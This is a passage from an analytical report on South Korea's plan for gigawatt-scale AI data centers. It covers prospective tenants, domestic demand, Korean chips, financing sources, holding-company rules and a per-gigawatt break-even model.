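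**Anthropic**, the American company that makes the Claude models, signed a memorandum stating its intention to take part in SK Telecom's data centers. 전 (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 앞둔 SKT...지분 매각·AI 투자 재원에 달린 셈법*, found no confirmation by mid-November that the memorandum had led to a contract for a fixed amount of computing over a fixed term. SK Telecom has owned Anthropic shares since 2023, which gives it good access to Anthropic but does not oblige Anthropic to rent anything.

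**OpenAI** signed a memorandum with SK in October 2025 for a data center in the southwest. A month later, SK Telecom (2025) presented the data center as part of a plan to make South Korea Asia's biggest AI hub. Reports at the time put its initial size at only about 20 MW. *SK Forms 'AI Alliance' with NVIDIA, Microsoft, and Anthropic* (Kim, 2026) reports that Chey Tae-won of SK and Sam Altman of OpenAI discussed long-term cooperation on infrastructure and memory at the 2026 summit, but it does not mention a new agreement.

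**Nvidia** would supply SK Telecom's 2 GW site, but SK Telecom would still have to find users for it. In June, NVIDIA (2026) said that the planned cloud would serve companies and industries across South Korea. In July, NVIDIA (2026) said that it would "serve global compute demand", with a focus on the Asia-Pacific region. The companies had settled on 2 GW between the two announcements, and they may have concluded that Korean customers could not use all of it. Nvidia also warned readers not to rely on the July press release for "any contract, commitment, or investment decision".

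SK Telecom has set up a subsidiary, SK Hyper, to find tenants, secure sites and build substations, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom establishes AI data centre unit for planned 15 GW build-out*. On 4 November SK Telecom told investors that SK Hyper was discussing terms for gigawatt-scale sites with three or four global companies. It wants enough customers for the initial capacity by mid-2027 and plans to open in phases from the second half of 2029, 전 reported. That schedule leaves at most six months to open 5 GW before the government's deadline.

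**Naver** has gone furthest in turning summit announcements into contracts. Nam and Lee (2026) described its July agreement with the Canadian investment company Brookfield as nonbinding in *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms*. In October, Naver and Brookfield signed a $9 billion deal under which a Brookfield company will own the processors and Naver's cloud business will use them to serve customers (Telecompaper's *Naver seals USD 9 bln Brookfield deal for AI factory expansion*).

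On 12 November Naver announced its first customer, an unnamed American company that specializes in inference (running trained models to answer users). *What Does Naver Do?* (Sean, 2026) reports that the customer will pay about 2 trillion won over four to five years for roughly 20 MW. Naver says it is talking to more than ten companies about the remaining 180 MW.

MLex's *South Korea unveils nearly $1tr in AI initiatives at San Francisco event* (2026) listed Samsung SDS among the companies expanding data center capacity with American partners. Samsung SDS's summit agreement with Anthropic covers training engineers, joint marketing and the use of Claude in Korean companies, including Samsung's, but it does not reserve any computing capacity.

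Kim Yong-beom counted about 5 GW at the summit, which matches the sum of SK Telecom's 2 GW with Nvidia, Naver's long-term goal of 1 GW, and 1 GW each for Anthropic and AWS. If he added these up to reach his total, almost all of it still consists of memoranda, letters of intent and long-term goals.

### Korean companies

The largest Korean orders date from October 2025, when Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 processors to the country. Nvidia's *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution* lists about 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai Motor, and 60,000 for Naver. At 2 kilowatts each, the processors would need about 0.5 GW, or 6% of the first phase's capacity.

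Even that overstates how much capacity Korean companies would rent at the new sites, because the biggest manufacturers are building their own data centers. In November, Samsung SDS began work on a 60 MW center in Gumi, in the southeast, expandable to 120 MW. It will serve Samsung companies and outside customers, with a focus on factories and robots (Nam, 2026, *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi*). Hyundai's planned center at Saemangeum is also outside the 8.4 GW.

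Robots may need less data center capacity than the government's emphasis on physical AI suggests. Developers use many processors to train a robot's model and to simulate factories, but the finished robot does much of its computing on board. Hyundai's 50,000 processors would draw about 100 MW. Ten companies with programs as large as Hyundai's would use only about 1 GW of the planned 8.4 GW, and South Korea does not have ten manufacturers of that size.

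Ordinary office and consumer use could grow much more. Chey wants every citizen to have an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. But much of this demand would reach Korean data centers only if foreign AI companies chose to serve Korean users from there. When a Samsung employee uses Claude, Anthropic decides where the model runs, so Anthropic's memorandum with SK Telecom is more important than the number of Korean companies that buy Claude.

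### The Korean government

The government is a useful early customer, but its demand is far too small to fill the sites. Its 50,000 processors would draw about 100 MW, just over 1% of the first phase. It bought the first 13,000 with about 1.46 trillion won from its 2025 budget and placed them with Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao. The 15,000 processors planned for the National AI Computing Center at Solaseado are probably part of the 50,000.

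The national AI model program needs even less capacity. In 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to develop Korean models: LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, NC AI (the AI subsidiary of the game company NCSoft), and the startup Upstage. It planned to drop the weaker teams in stages. If each team used 1,000 processors, about the maximum the ministry planned to lend at first, all five together would need around 10 MW.

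The program could increase demand indirectly if ministries, banks and hospitals adopted its models for data they do not want to send abroad. Running a model for millions of people takes far more computing over time than training it. But Korean models would first have to win users from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The state can encourage that switch in public offices, but not easily elsewhere.

### Korean chips and software

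The government wants the new data centers to use Korean processors and software wherever it can. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon promised to support both Nvidia-style graphics processors and Korean neural processing units (NPUs), chips designed specifically for AI, according to mt.co.kr's *AIDC Alliance Launches... "AI Data Centers Must Become Export Factories" (Comprehensive)* (2026). Han reported that the state-backed National Growth Fund has invested in Upstage and the two best-known NPU companies, FuriosaAI and Rebellions.

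FuriosaAI and Rebellions both concentrate on chips for inference, a market that is easier to enter than training because the chips have to run a finished model cheaply, while training ties thousands of processors together for weeks. FuriosaAI's RNGD card uses little power and needs no liquid cooling. In 2025, LG tested the card on LG's own models and got 2.25 times as much output per watt as from the graphics processors used for comparison. Rebellions makes a larger chip with more memory. Samsung manufactures that chip in South Korea, whereas FuriosaAI relies on TSMC in Taiwan, so buying a Korean-designed chip does not always help Korean factories.

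Their production is still tiny compared with the plan. FuriosaAI received its first 4,000 mass-produced cards in January 2026. An eight-card server draws about 3 kilowatts, so all 4,000 would need about 1.5 MW. Using the planned 8.4 GW would take more than 5,000 batches of that size.

Finding customers is a bigger obstacle for Korean chips than production. Large AI companies have spent years adapting their software to Nvidia's processors or to chips designed by Amazon and Google, and a tenant like Anthropic would choose its own hardware. SK Telecom's 2 GW site and Naver's 200 MW site are designed around Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia now owns about 4% of Naver. Korean chips therefore have their best chance in inference for the government and Korean companies, which need only a small part of the planned capacity.

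The science ministry also signed a memorandum at the summit with AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, on data centers that combine different makers' processors. Software that runs on several kinds of chip would make it easier to add Korean chips, but also to buy from AMD, which has far more money and customers than FuriosaAI or Rebellions.

### The AI Data Center Alliance and exports

The government and industry launched the AI Data Center Alliance on 29 July to coordinate the 18.4 GW plan. Bae and SK Telecom's chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, lead it. A 12-member committee includes GS, LG Electronics, FuriosaAI, the electrical equipment maker LS Electric, and the main Korean cloud and telephone companies, according to Shin & Kim.

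The alliance has three divisions. Naver Cloud leads the demand division. LG Electronics leads the supply division, which is to develop Korean processors, power equipment and cooling. Kakao leads the foundation division, which works on regulation and training. The divisions were to finish their plans by the end of September. A dedicated government agency and the first official data center clusters are due in early 2027.

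The members of the demand division build and run data centers. They are potential buyers of Korean equipment and cloud software, which they will try out in large test sites, but they are not the companies that would rent 8.4 GW of computing, so the division's name is misleading. The committee also has no foreign AI companies, although the plan depends on them.

An export task force is to help Korean companies sell complete data centers abroad, including design, construction, equipment and operation. w.media's *South Korea launches public-private AI data center alliance* (2026) names the United Arab Emirates as one target market. South Korea has experience with large projects there, since Kepco led construction of the four-reactor Barakah nuclear plant. SK has also signed memoranda in Vietnam with Nghe An Province and the National Innovation Center, according to AAP's *SK Group Establishes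 Foundation for AI Collaboration with Vietnam*.

Korean companies can offer memory, transformers, cooling systems and skilled builders, but they have not yet finished a site of the size they want to sell. Ulsan and Donghae would be the first examples they could show buyers, but not before 2027 or 2028. Selling data centers abroad would also not bring users to the ones in Korea.

Bae and Jung also use "export" for computing that foreign customers buy over the network from sites in South Korea. Such exports are plausible because a signal takes a small fraction of a second to reach Tokyo or Singapore, and electricity is a small part of the price. Naver's first contract works out to 20 to 25 trillion won per gigawatt a year, while electricity for a gigawatt site would cost about 1.26 trillion won a year. A country with power at half the Korean price would have an advantage of only about 3% of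 revenue.

The US government could make both kinds of export harder. Korea Pro linked the Donghae project to American scrutiny of government support for exports. In November, the US Trade Representative complained about subsidized chip capacity, and data centers built with state funds and sold abroad could prompt a similar complaint. The United States also promotes packages of American AI technology to foreign governments, and Korean packages could compete with them. Nvidia processors need an American export license to be sold to the Emirates, so Washington would have some control over any sale there that included them.

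### Too much capacity or too little

The prices customers are already paying suggest a shortage of computing capacity. At the price in Naver's first contract, a gigawatt would earn back SK Telecom's estimated cost of 70 trillion won in about three to three and a half years, before electricity, staff and interest. Customers rarely accept such high prices when they have plenty of alternatives. Memory makers have sold most of their output years ahead, which also suggests that the world's AI companies want more computing than they can get. Chey told the San Francisco summit that demand was growing much faster than expected and that the plan was "a realistic figure".

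He has an interest in that conclusion, since SK sells both the memory and the data centers. Korean lenders were more cautious. An industry source told Choi (2026), in *Big AI ambitions, cautious lenders*, that lenders still had questions about "real demand for AI data centers and GPUs". Brookfield signed with Naver soon afterwards and the first customer followed, which partly answers that doubt for a 200 MW site, but not for the 8.4 GW plan, which is 42 times as large.

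If customers rented all 8.4 GW at Naver's price, they would pay about 170 to 210 trillion won a year, or 7% to 8% of South Korea's 2024 GDP. The price would probably fall before spending reached that level. Rental prices for Nvidia's H100, the leading AI processor of 2023, dropped by more than half in the following two years as supply grew and newer models arrived. The Korean sites would also open at the same time as many others in the United States, the Gulf and the rest of Asia.

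Customers' contracts may also end before the processors are paid for. Naver has guaranteed its payments to Brookfield's company for up to eight years, but its first customer has signed for only four or five. Naver would then have to find another customer for processors that were several years old, or pay for them itself.

Data centers are still more likely to go unbuilt than to stand empty, so weak demand would mainly cause delays and smaller sites. SK Telecom said in July that it would build "preemptively", but by November its policy was to find customers first and then use their contracts to raise outside money. GS has not named a tenant for its first 100 MW at Donghae, so it is taking more risk unless it already has one. According to The Korea Times, President Lee said at the groundbreaking that the site would be "a catalyst for attracting early investment from global companies", which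 suggests that he expected the customers to come later.

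## How the data centers would be paid for

The first phase of data centers is to cost 550 trillion won, but SK Telecom, GS and Naver together bring in about 10 trillion won of cash a year. Tenants, investors and lenders would have to provide at least nine-tenths of the money. The largest financing signed so far is Naver's $9 billion deal with Brookfield for 200 MW. SK Telecom's board has approved 0.75 trillion won for SK Hyper, the subsidiary that is to develop SK's 5 GW.

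### Cost per gigawatt

| Plan | Total cost (won) | Capacity | Cost per gigawatt (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 550 trillion | 8.4 GW | 65.5 trillion |
| Second phase | At least 450 trillion | 10 GW | At least 45 trillion |
| SK's plan to 2035 | 1,000 trillion | 15 GW | 66.7 trillion |
| SK's first 5 GW, October estimate | 463 trillion | 5 GW | 93 trillion |
| Donghae with equipment | Up to 120 trillion | 2.4 GW | Up to 50 trillion |
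| Donghae without equipment | 30 trillion | 2.4 GW | 12.5 trillion |

The second phase probably looks cheaper only because of rounding. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon put the total for both phases at "over 1,000 trillion won", according to Al Bawaba's *South Korea to invest $650 billion into AI data centers by 2035* (2026). Subtracting the first phase leaves at least 450 trillion won for the second. But SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said SK's 15 GW alone would cost 1,000 trillion won, according to 界面新闻's *SK集团董事长崔泰源：到2035年建设15GW AI数据中心，总投资达1000万亿韩元* (2026). If SK's first 5 GW cost 350 trillion won, or 70 trillion per gigawatt, its other 10 GW would cost 65 trillion per gigawatt.

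Any total depends mainly on how much computing equipment it includes. GS allows up to 90 trillion won for equipment at Donghae, or 37.5 trillion per gigawatt. Two recent deals suggest this is too low. Naver's deal with Brookfield works out to about 60 trillion won per gigawatt if all the money is for equipment. A Hyundai Motor project company is raising 2.2 trillion won for about 20,000 processors, which comes to 55 trillion per gigawatt if each uses 2 kilowatts. At Hyundai's price, Donghae would cost about 160 trillion won instead of 120 trillion. GS may plan to use cheaper processors or expect prices to fall before it fills the second stage.

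SK's cost estimates conflict. In July SK Telecom put the cost of a gigawatt at about 70 trillion won, which implies about 350 trillion won for the first 5 GW. In October SK Hyper's chief executive, Chung Suk-geun, said the same 5 GW needed $350 billion, or 463 trillion won, according to 财闻's *SK电信旗下公司寻求3500亿美元融资建设AI数据中心* (2026). Higher memory prices could explain part of the increase. Since both totals begin with 350, someone may also have confused won with dollars. EconoTimes' *SK Hyper Seeks Outside Funding for Five-Gigawatt Data Center Phase* (2026) also gives the figure in dollars, but both reports may be based on the same Bloomberg interview.

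In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. A few months later IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, put it at about $80 billion. SK Telecom's figure of 70 trillion won was equal to about $46 billion at the exchange rate The Korea Times used in July, and about $53 billion at the October rate of 1,323 won to the dollar. Converge Digest rounded it to $50 billion. The July conversion is slightly below Huang's range, and the October one is within it.

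### What the three companies can afford

The company figures in this table are approximate. Share prices have moved a lot since the end of 2025, but no plausible rise would change the comparison much.

| Company | Cost of its first-phase capacity (won) | Cash from operations, 2024 | Debt, end of 2024 | Market value, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 350 trillion | 5 trillion | 10 trillion | 11 trillion |
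| GS Holdings | Up to 120 trillion | 3 trillion | 9 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Naver | About 65 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 4 trillion | 38 trillion |

If the three companies stopped paying dividends and halted all other investment, their cash from three years would cover about 30 trillion won, or 5% of the first phase. Doubling their debts would add another 23 trillion won. Naver is in the best position, because it is worth more than half of what its gigawatt of data centers would cost and has set no date for most of it. GS could not easily pay even for the empty buildings at Donghae, which would cost 30 trillion won.

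SK Telecom's parent, the holding company SK Inc., could not cover the shortfall either. It was worth about 19 trillion won at the end of 2025 and owed around 10 trillion won, not counting its subsidiaries' debts. Most of its income is dividends and fees from the group's companies.

Chey does not seem to expect SK to pay for the data centers itself. In June he said SK would invest more than 100 trillion won a year in South Korea over the next ten years, Reuters reported. SK's chip and data center plans together would cost 210 trillion won a year, but the chip plan alone would cost 110 trillion, which fits his figure. He may have left out the data centers because he expects most of that money to come from outside, or he may have given a cautious minimum.

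### Where the rest could come from

SK Telecom says its funding will come from its own investment, strategic partners, customers' long-term commitments and project finance, according to The Korea Times. Its own investment so far is at most 0.75 trillion won for SK Hyper, to be paid in phases through 2030, BTW Media reported. That is 0.2% of the July cost estimate for 5 GW. SK Telecom could also sell its shares in Anthropic, but even 10 trillion won from such a sale would pay for only a seventh of a gigawatt.

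SK Telecom has no direct claim on **SK Hynix's profits**, the seemingly obvious source of funding, because the two are sister companies within the group. SK Inc. owns about a third of SK Square, an investment company that owns about a fifth of SK Hynix. If SK Hynix paid 100 won in dividends and SK Square passed on its whole share, SK Inc. would get about 6 won. SK Hynix's other owners would have good reason to object if it financed a sister company's data centers on generous terms, and since 2025 Korean law has required directors to act in the interests of all shareholders. SK Hynix also has fabs to build. It raised about 40 trillion won with its Nasdaq listing in July, but *최태원 '40조 투자 실탄' 확보...SK하이닉스, 10일 밤 美나스닥서 첫 거래* (조, 2026) described even that as only part of what its fabs will cost.

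**Tenants that bring their own equipment** would reduce developers' costs the most. When SK and AWS announced the 100 MW Ulsan site in 2025, they estimated its cost at about 7 trillion won. AWS was to invest $4 billion, more than three-quarters of the total. The remainder comes to about 15 trillion won per gigawatt, close to GS's cost for the buildings at Donghae. If every SK tenant did the same, SK and its investors would need about 75 trillion won for 5 GW instead of 350 trillion. The tenant would bear the risk of its processors losing value, but SK could still be left with an expensive building if the tenant moved out.

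**Outside shareholders** can buy part of a project company, a separate company that owns a single site. Edaily reports that SK is already raising money for its data center business this way, by selling shares to the American investment firm KKR and a consortium of the Korean firms IMM and Stonebridge. Shareholders lose their money first if a project fails, so they expect a higher return than lenders. SK gives up part of the profit, but it can lose no more than it put in unless it has promised lenders extra support.

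In **project finance**, lenders expect such a company to repay its loan from the project's income alone, so they examine the tenant's contract more closely than the building. A company with a 15-year lease to Amazon can borrow a large sum at a low rate, but one without a tenant can borrow very little, which is why SK Hyper wants customers before it builds. In October Chung said that SK Hyper was still negotiating with the government for more sites, so for part of the 5 GW it has neither a tenant nor land to offer as security.

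Lenders can also take the processors as security. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing, has borrowed billions of dollars against its Nvidia processors and customer contracts since 2023. Processors lose value fast, so the borrower has to repay most of the loan within about five years. If the tenant stopped paying in the third year, the lender would have to sell or rent out used processors, probably when other lenders were doing the same.

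**Ordinary bonds** put the whole company at risk instead of one site. SK Telecom can borrow cheaply because its telephone business produces steady income and it has the highest domestic credit rating. If it borrowed 50 trillion won, a seventh of what its 5 GW of data centers would cost, its debt would multiply by six and it would almost certainly lose that rating. It would also have to compete for buyers with Kepco, which needs to sell bonds to fund the grid.

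Leasing spares a company the upfront cost of buying processors, but the company still bears the risk of losing customers. Naver has guaranteed Brookfield's company that it will pay for the processors at Sejong even if its customers leave. Brookfield's main risk is that Naver cannot pay.

**Nvidia and the cloud companies** might invest too. Nvidia's Huang spoke of significant investments in Naver when he met President Lee in July but didn't name a sum, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). Nvidia has since bought roughly 4% of Naver, a stake that would have been worth 1.5 trillion won at the end of 2025, about an eighth of the Brookfield deal. SK Telecom and Nvidia have agreed only to "pursue investment cooperation" for the planned 2 GW site, asiae.co.kr reported.

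An investment by Nvidia is partly a discount, because much of the money returns to Nvidia as payment for processors. It helps a builder get started and may reassure other investors, but it is weak evidence of demand, since Nvidia profits from selling the processors even if the data center later has too few customers to use them all.

### The holding company rules

South Korea limits how a holding company can control other companies through layers of subsidiaries. SK Inc. is the holding company, SK Telecom and SK Square are its subsidiaries, and SK Hyper and SK Hynix are one level below them. Companies at the level of SK Hyper and SK Hynix must own 100% of any Korean subsidiary. So SK Hyper could not put a site into a project company and sell 40% of that company to KKR while keeping control.

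SK has three workable ways around this. SK Telecom could own the project company directly, in which case outsiders could hold up to half of it. Investors could buy shares in SK Hyper itself. An outside investor could also take control of the project company, so that it no longer counted as part of SK, but this would make SK a minority partner in the data centers. GS has more freedom if GS AI Infrastructure sits directly under GS's holding company, as it appears to. Naver has no holding company, so these ownership limits do not apply to it.

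In July a lawmaker introduced a bill to lower the ownership requirement for jointly funded chip ventures from 100% to 50%, according to Wang (2026) in *South Korean bill could let SK Hynix bring in outside investors*. 반 reported that the government and the ruling party wanted the change for fabs outside the capital region. The aim was to let companies put less of their own money into plants costing tens of trillions of won, according to 김 (2026) in *반도체 투자 위해 지주사 규제 완화…증손회사 50% 특례 '쟁점'*.

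The 50% exception is controversial because it would let a group control large assets with little money. SK Inc.'s indirect economic interest in SK Hynix is about 6%. If SK Hynix owned half of a fab company, SK Inc.'s interest in that company would be about 3%, and that of Chey, who owns about 18% of SK Inc., would be around 0.6%, but the group would still run the fab. Supporters can answer that SK Hynix would be sharing the cost of a fab, not acquiring an unrelated business. That argument is stronger for one expensive fab than for an exception open to every group.

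The bill was written for chips, so it may not help the data centers. w.media reported a plan to designate the centers as a national strategic industry, but a later law would have to connect that status to the ownership rules.

The Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, was meanwhile tightening other rules. In July it proposed raising the stake that a group must keep in newly listed lower-level subsidiaries from 30% to 50%, the level for unlisted ones, according to 반. If SK Telecom listed SK Hyper, it could then sell up to 50% of it instead of 70%. A draft decree would also stop groups from using special-purpose companies to guarantee their affiliates' debts, according to 이데일리's *CVC 우회투자·SPC 채무보증 차단...공정위, 규제 강화* (2026). This would protect healthy companies from an affiliate's collapse, but lenders to a data center would have to rely more on its tenant and less on the parent group.

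### Public money

The National Growth Fund, which combines state-backed and private money for strategic industries, is the largest public source. The government raised the fund's planned size from 150 trillion to 200 trillion won in July, according to 박 and 김 (2026), in *국민성장펀드 50조 늘려 200조… 우주항공 등 미래전략산업도 지원 [주요 부처 업무보고]*. Even the whole fund would cover only 36% of the first phase, and it also has to support chips, batteries, aerospace and other industries. Its approval target for 2026 was 30 trillion won, and 박 (2026) reported in *국민성장펀드에 7.2조원 뭉칫돈···첨단산업 모험자본 공급 본격화* that approvals had passed 32 trillion by 2 December.

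| Public support | Amount (won) | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth fund, Hyundai's processors for Saemangeum | 2.2 trillion, including private money | Approved on 26 November |
| Growth fund, wind farm for Naver's data center and two factories | 0.16 trillion in total | Announced in June |
| Growth fund, large AI data centers | No sum | Under review in July |
| Future Response Fund | No sum | Planned |
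| Tax credits for strategic technologies | 15% of eligible investment | In force |

The Hyundai loan is outside the 8.4 GW, but it is the clearest example of how the fund might finance a data center. Hyundai's project company, HMG AI Factory, will buy the processors and rent them to Hyundai, Kia and other companies in the group. According to *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인* (도, 2026), shareholders provide 441 billion won and lenders provide 1.76 trillion. The shareholders' money comes from Hyundai companies (225 billion) and the state-backed part of the fund (216 billion). The loans come from the state-backed part (1 trillion) and private institutions (763 billion).

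The state is therefore taking on about 55% of the 2.2 trillion won, including almost half of the riskiest part, while Hyundai pays only a tenth upfront. The project is still fairly safe, because the tenants are profitable companies in the same group. SK and GS would need the same help for a site whose tenants may be foreign AI companies. If the state covered the same share as it does for Hyundai, it would have to provide about 300 trillion won for the first phase, more than the entire fund.

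The breakdown also shows that "approved" sums can overstate public money, since this one includes what Hyundai and private lenders will pay. The wind farm, in Yeongyang in the southeast, is more directly connected to the plan. It shares 160 billion won with a cable factory and a maker of chip substrates, according to 이데일리's *국민성장펀드, 네이버 풍력·LS전선·심텍에 1600억 지원* (2026). In July, the Financial Services Commission, the financial regulator, was reviewing support for the large data centers themselves through the fund, w.media reported.

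**Tax credits** for the data centers could be large but hard to use. Large companies can deduct from their tax 15% of what they invest in facilities for listed strategic technologies, and the government added AI to the list in 2025. If everything in a one-gigawatt site qualified, the credit would be 10.5 trillion won. But a large company must still pay at least 17% of its taxable profit in tax. The top rate is 25%, so credits can reduce its tax by at most about 8% of that profit. Unused credits expire after ten years, so the owner would need about 130 trillion won of taxable profit in that time to use the full credit for one gigawatt. A new project company would earn far less. If Brookfield or AWS owns the processors, it would normally receive any credit for them instead of Naver or SK.

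The planned **Future Response Fund** would be financed by windfall chip taxes. It would support housing, jobs and start-ups for people in their 20s and 30s as well as the megaprojects, Connor reported. The fund could be large, because at the profit rates of the third quarter of 2026, Samsung's chip business and SK Hynix would owe very roughly 130 to 190 trillion won a year in corporate tax. About 40% of most national tax revenue goes automatically to local governments and schools, which would leave around 80 to 110 trillion won. The state could then contribute substantially to the data centers for as long as the boom lasted. However, both its tax revenue and the value of the data centers would depend on AI demand, so they could fall at the same time.

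### Korean money promised to the United States

In a 2025 trade agreement, South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, a sum unrelated to SK Hyper's estimate of the same amount. The pledge includes $200 billion in cash, limited to $20 billion a year, and the rest is for shipbuilding. The yearly limit equals about 26 trillion won, nearly as much as the National Growth Fund's target for 2026.

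Some of the money may go to power stations for American data centers. *南韓推2035電力戰略 百兆韓元投資美國確保AI半導體供電* (吳, 2026) describes a 6.47 GW gas plant in Texas that South Korea would finance alone, for $22.3 billion over seven years. The plant would supply a nearby AI campus from 2029. A nuclear program of eight reactors could take up to another $120 billion, with as much as $10 billion due before the end of 2026.

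These projects compete with the Korean data centers mainly for state-backed loans and dollars. They may also compete for builders and turbines, because Korean companies such as Doosan and Hyundai's construction business expect large orders from them. The gas plant may be a more attractive investment than a data center, because the buyer would pay a fixed monthly fee and cover the cost of fuel. But the promised 15% annual return needs checking, because equal payments adding up to the minimum of $44.6 billion over 20 years would return only about 8% a year.

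SK also plans for its investments and assets in the United States to exceed $45 billion by 2030, according to 조 (2026), in *유정준 SK그룹 부회장 "2030년까지 미국에 450억달러 이상 투자"*. That is nearly enough to build a gigawatt of data center capacity in South Korea.

### What one gigawatt would have to earn

In this example, the site's owner buys the processors and rents them out. The site costs 70 trillion won, SK Telecom's figure, with 15 trillion for the building and power equipment and 55 trillion for computing equipment. Lenders provide 80% of the money, as in Hyundai's project. The site holds 500,000 processors, and customers use them for 80% of the available hours.

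| Yearly cost | Assumption | Trillion won |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of computing equipment | 55 trillion over 5 years | 11.0 |
| Depreciation of the building | 15 trillion over 20 years | 0.75 |
| Interest in the first year | 5% on 56 trillion | 2.8 |
| Electricity | 7 TWh at 180 won per kilowatt-hour | 1.26 |
| Staff, repairs and insurance | Rough estimate | 1.0 |
| Total | | 16.8 |

The owner would need 16.8 trillion won of revenue a year to break even, or about 4,800 won ($3.60) for each hour that a customer uses a processor. To also give shareholders a 12% return on their 14 trillion won, it would need another 1.7 trillion won a year.

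The result depends mostly on how many hours the owner sells and how long the equipment lasts. Each row in the next table changes one assumption.

| Change | Revenue needed per year (won) | Price per processor-hour (won) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 trillion | 4,800 |
| 60% use | 16.5 trillion | 6,280 |
| Equipment lasts 4 years | 19.6 trillion | 5,580 |
| 7% interest | 17.9 trillion | 5,120 |
| Electricity costs 50% more | 17.4 trillion | 4,980 |
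| Site costs 93 trillion won | 22.3 trillion | 6,370 |

At 60% use, the owner would spend slightly less on electricity but sell a quarter fewer hours. It would have to charge 31% more per hour while weak demand was pushing prices down. If it kept the original price, it would lose about 3.9 trillion won a year, and the losses would exceed the shareholders' 14 trillion won in less than four years.

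The owner would probably run out of cash sooner. If it had to repay the loan in equal parts over five years, it would owe 14 trillion won in the first year, including interest. At 80% use, it would have about 14.5 trillion won left after running costs, barely enough to cover the payment. At 60%, it would have 10.7 trillion and miss a payment. Lenders would normally demand a larger margin from the start, which would mean a smaller loan, a longer loan or a higher price for the tenant.

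Naver's first customer will pay 20 to 25 trillion won per gigawatt a year. At that price, a fully rented site would make 3 to 8 trillion won per gigawatt a year before tax, and the owner would break even with between 66% and 84% of the capacity rented. Because such a customer reserves capacity for years, profit depends mainly on the share of the site under contract. This is a reasonable business while computing is scarce, but if the price fell by a third, even a fully rented site would lose money.

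If the tenant brings its own processors and pays for electricity, SK would have to recover only the 15 trillion won for the building, which comes to about 1.35 trillion won a year in depreciation and interest. SK would earn less in a boom under this arrangement, but it could survive a bad year.

The exchange rate also affects the cost, because the processors are priced in dollars. If the won fell from its October level to its June level, the equipment for one gigawatt would cost about 9 trillion won more. Contracts in dollars would protect the owner from this increase, and foreign tenants are more likely than Korean ones to accept them.

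### The doubts of lenders and investors

SK Hyper began looking for money at a bad time. In October investors were again arguing about whether AI would be profitable and worrying about credit risk in data centers, 财闻 reported. Korean lenders had already expressed doubts about demand. Credit analysts abroad have focused on the tenants. In September 2025 the rating agency Moody's warned that the American software company Oracle was relying on a few AI companies for its huge data center contracts. SK would also rely on a few companies if it filled 5 GW with the three or four customers it is negotiating with.

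Comparisons with the 2008 financial crisis, which Al Bawaba repeated in June, are less useful. Losses on American mortgages spread because banks around the world held mortgage debt, often without knowing how much. The danger from Korean data centers would depend on who lends the money. Korean banks had lent companies roughly 1,400 trillion won at the end of 2025. If they lent 80% of the first phase's cost, that total would grow by 440 trillion won, or almost a third, all of it lent to a few borrowers for one type of building. If tenants bought their own equipment, the loans for the buildings would be closer to 100 trillion won. Foreign lenders could provide part of either sum, so Korean banks would not have to bear all the losses if a project failed.

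Chung responds to such concerns by saying that SK Hyper will share the cost with tenants and outside investors and build only as fast as demand allows. That should reassure investors more than it reassures the government. SK Hyper hopes to complete its first outside funding round around the end of 2026 and raise the rest over the following three to four years. On that timetable, some of the money for the 5 GW would not arrive until 2030, after the government's deadline for opening the data centers.
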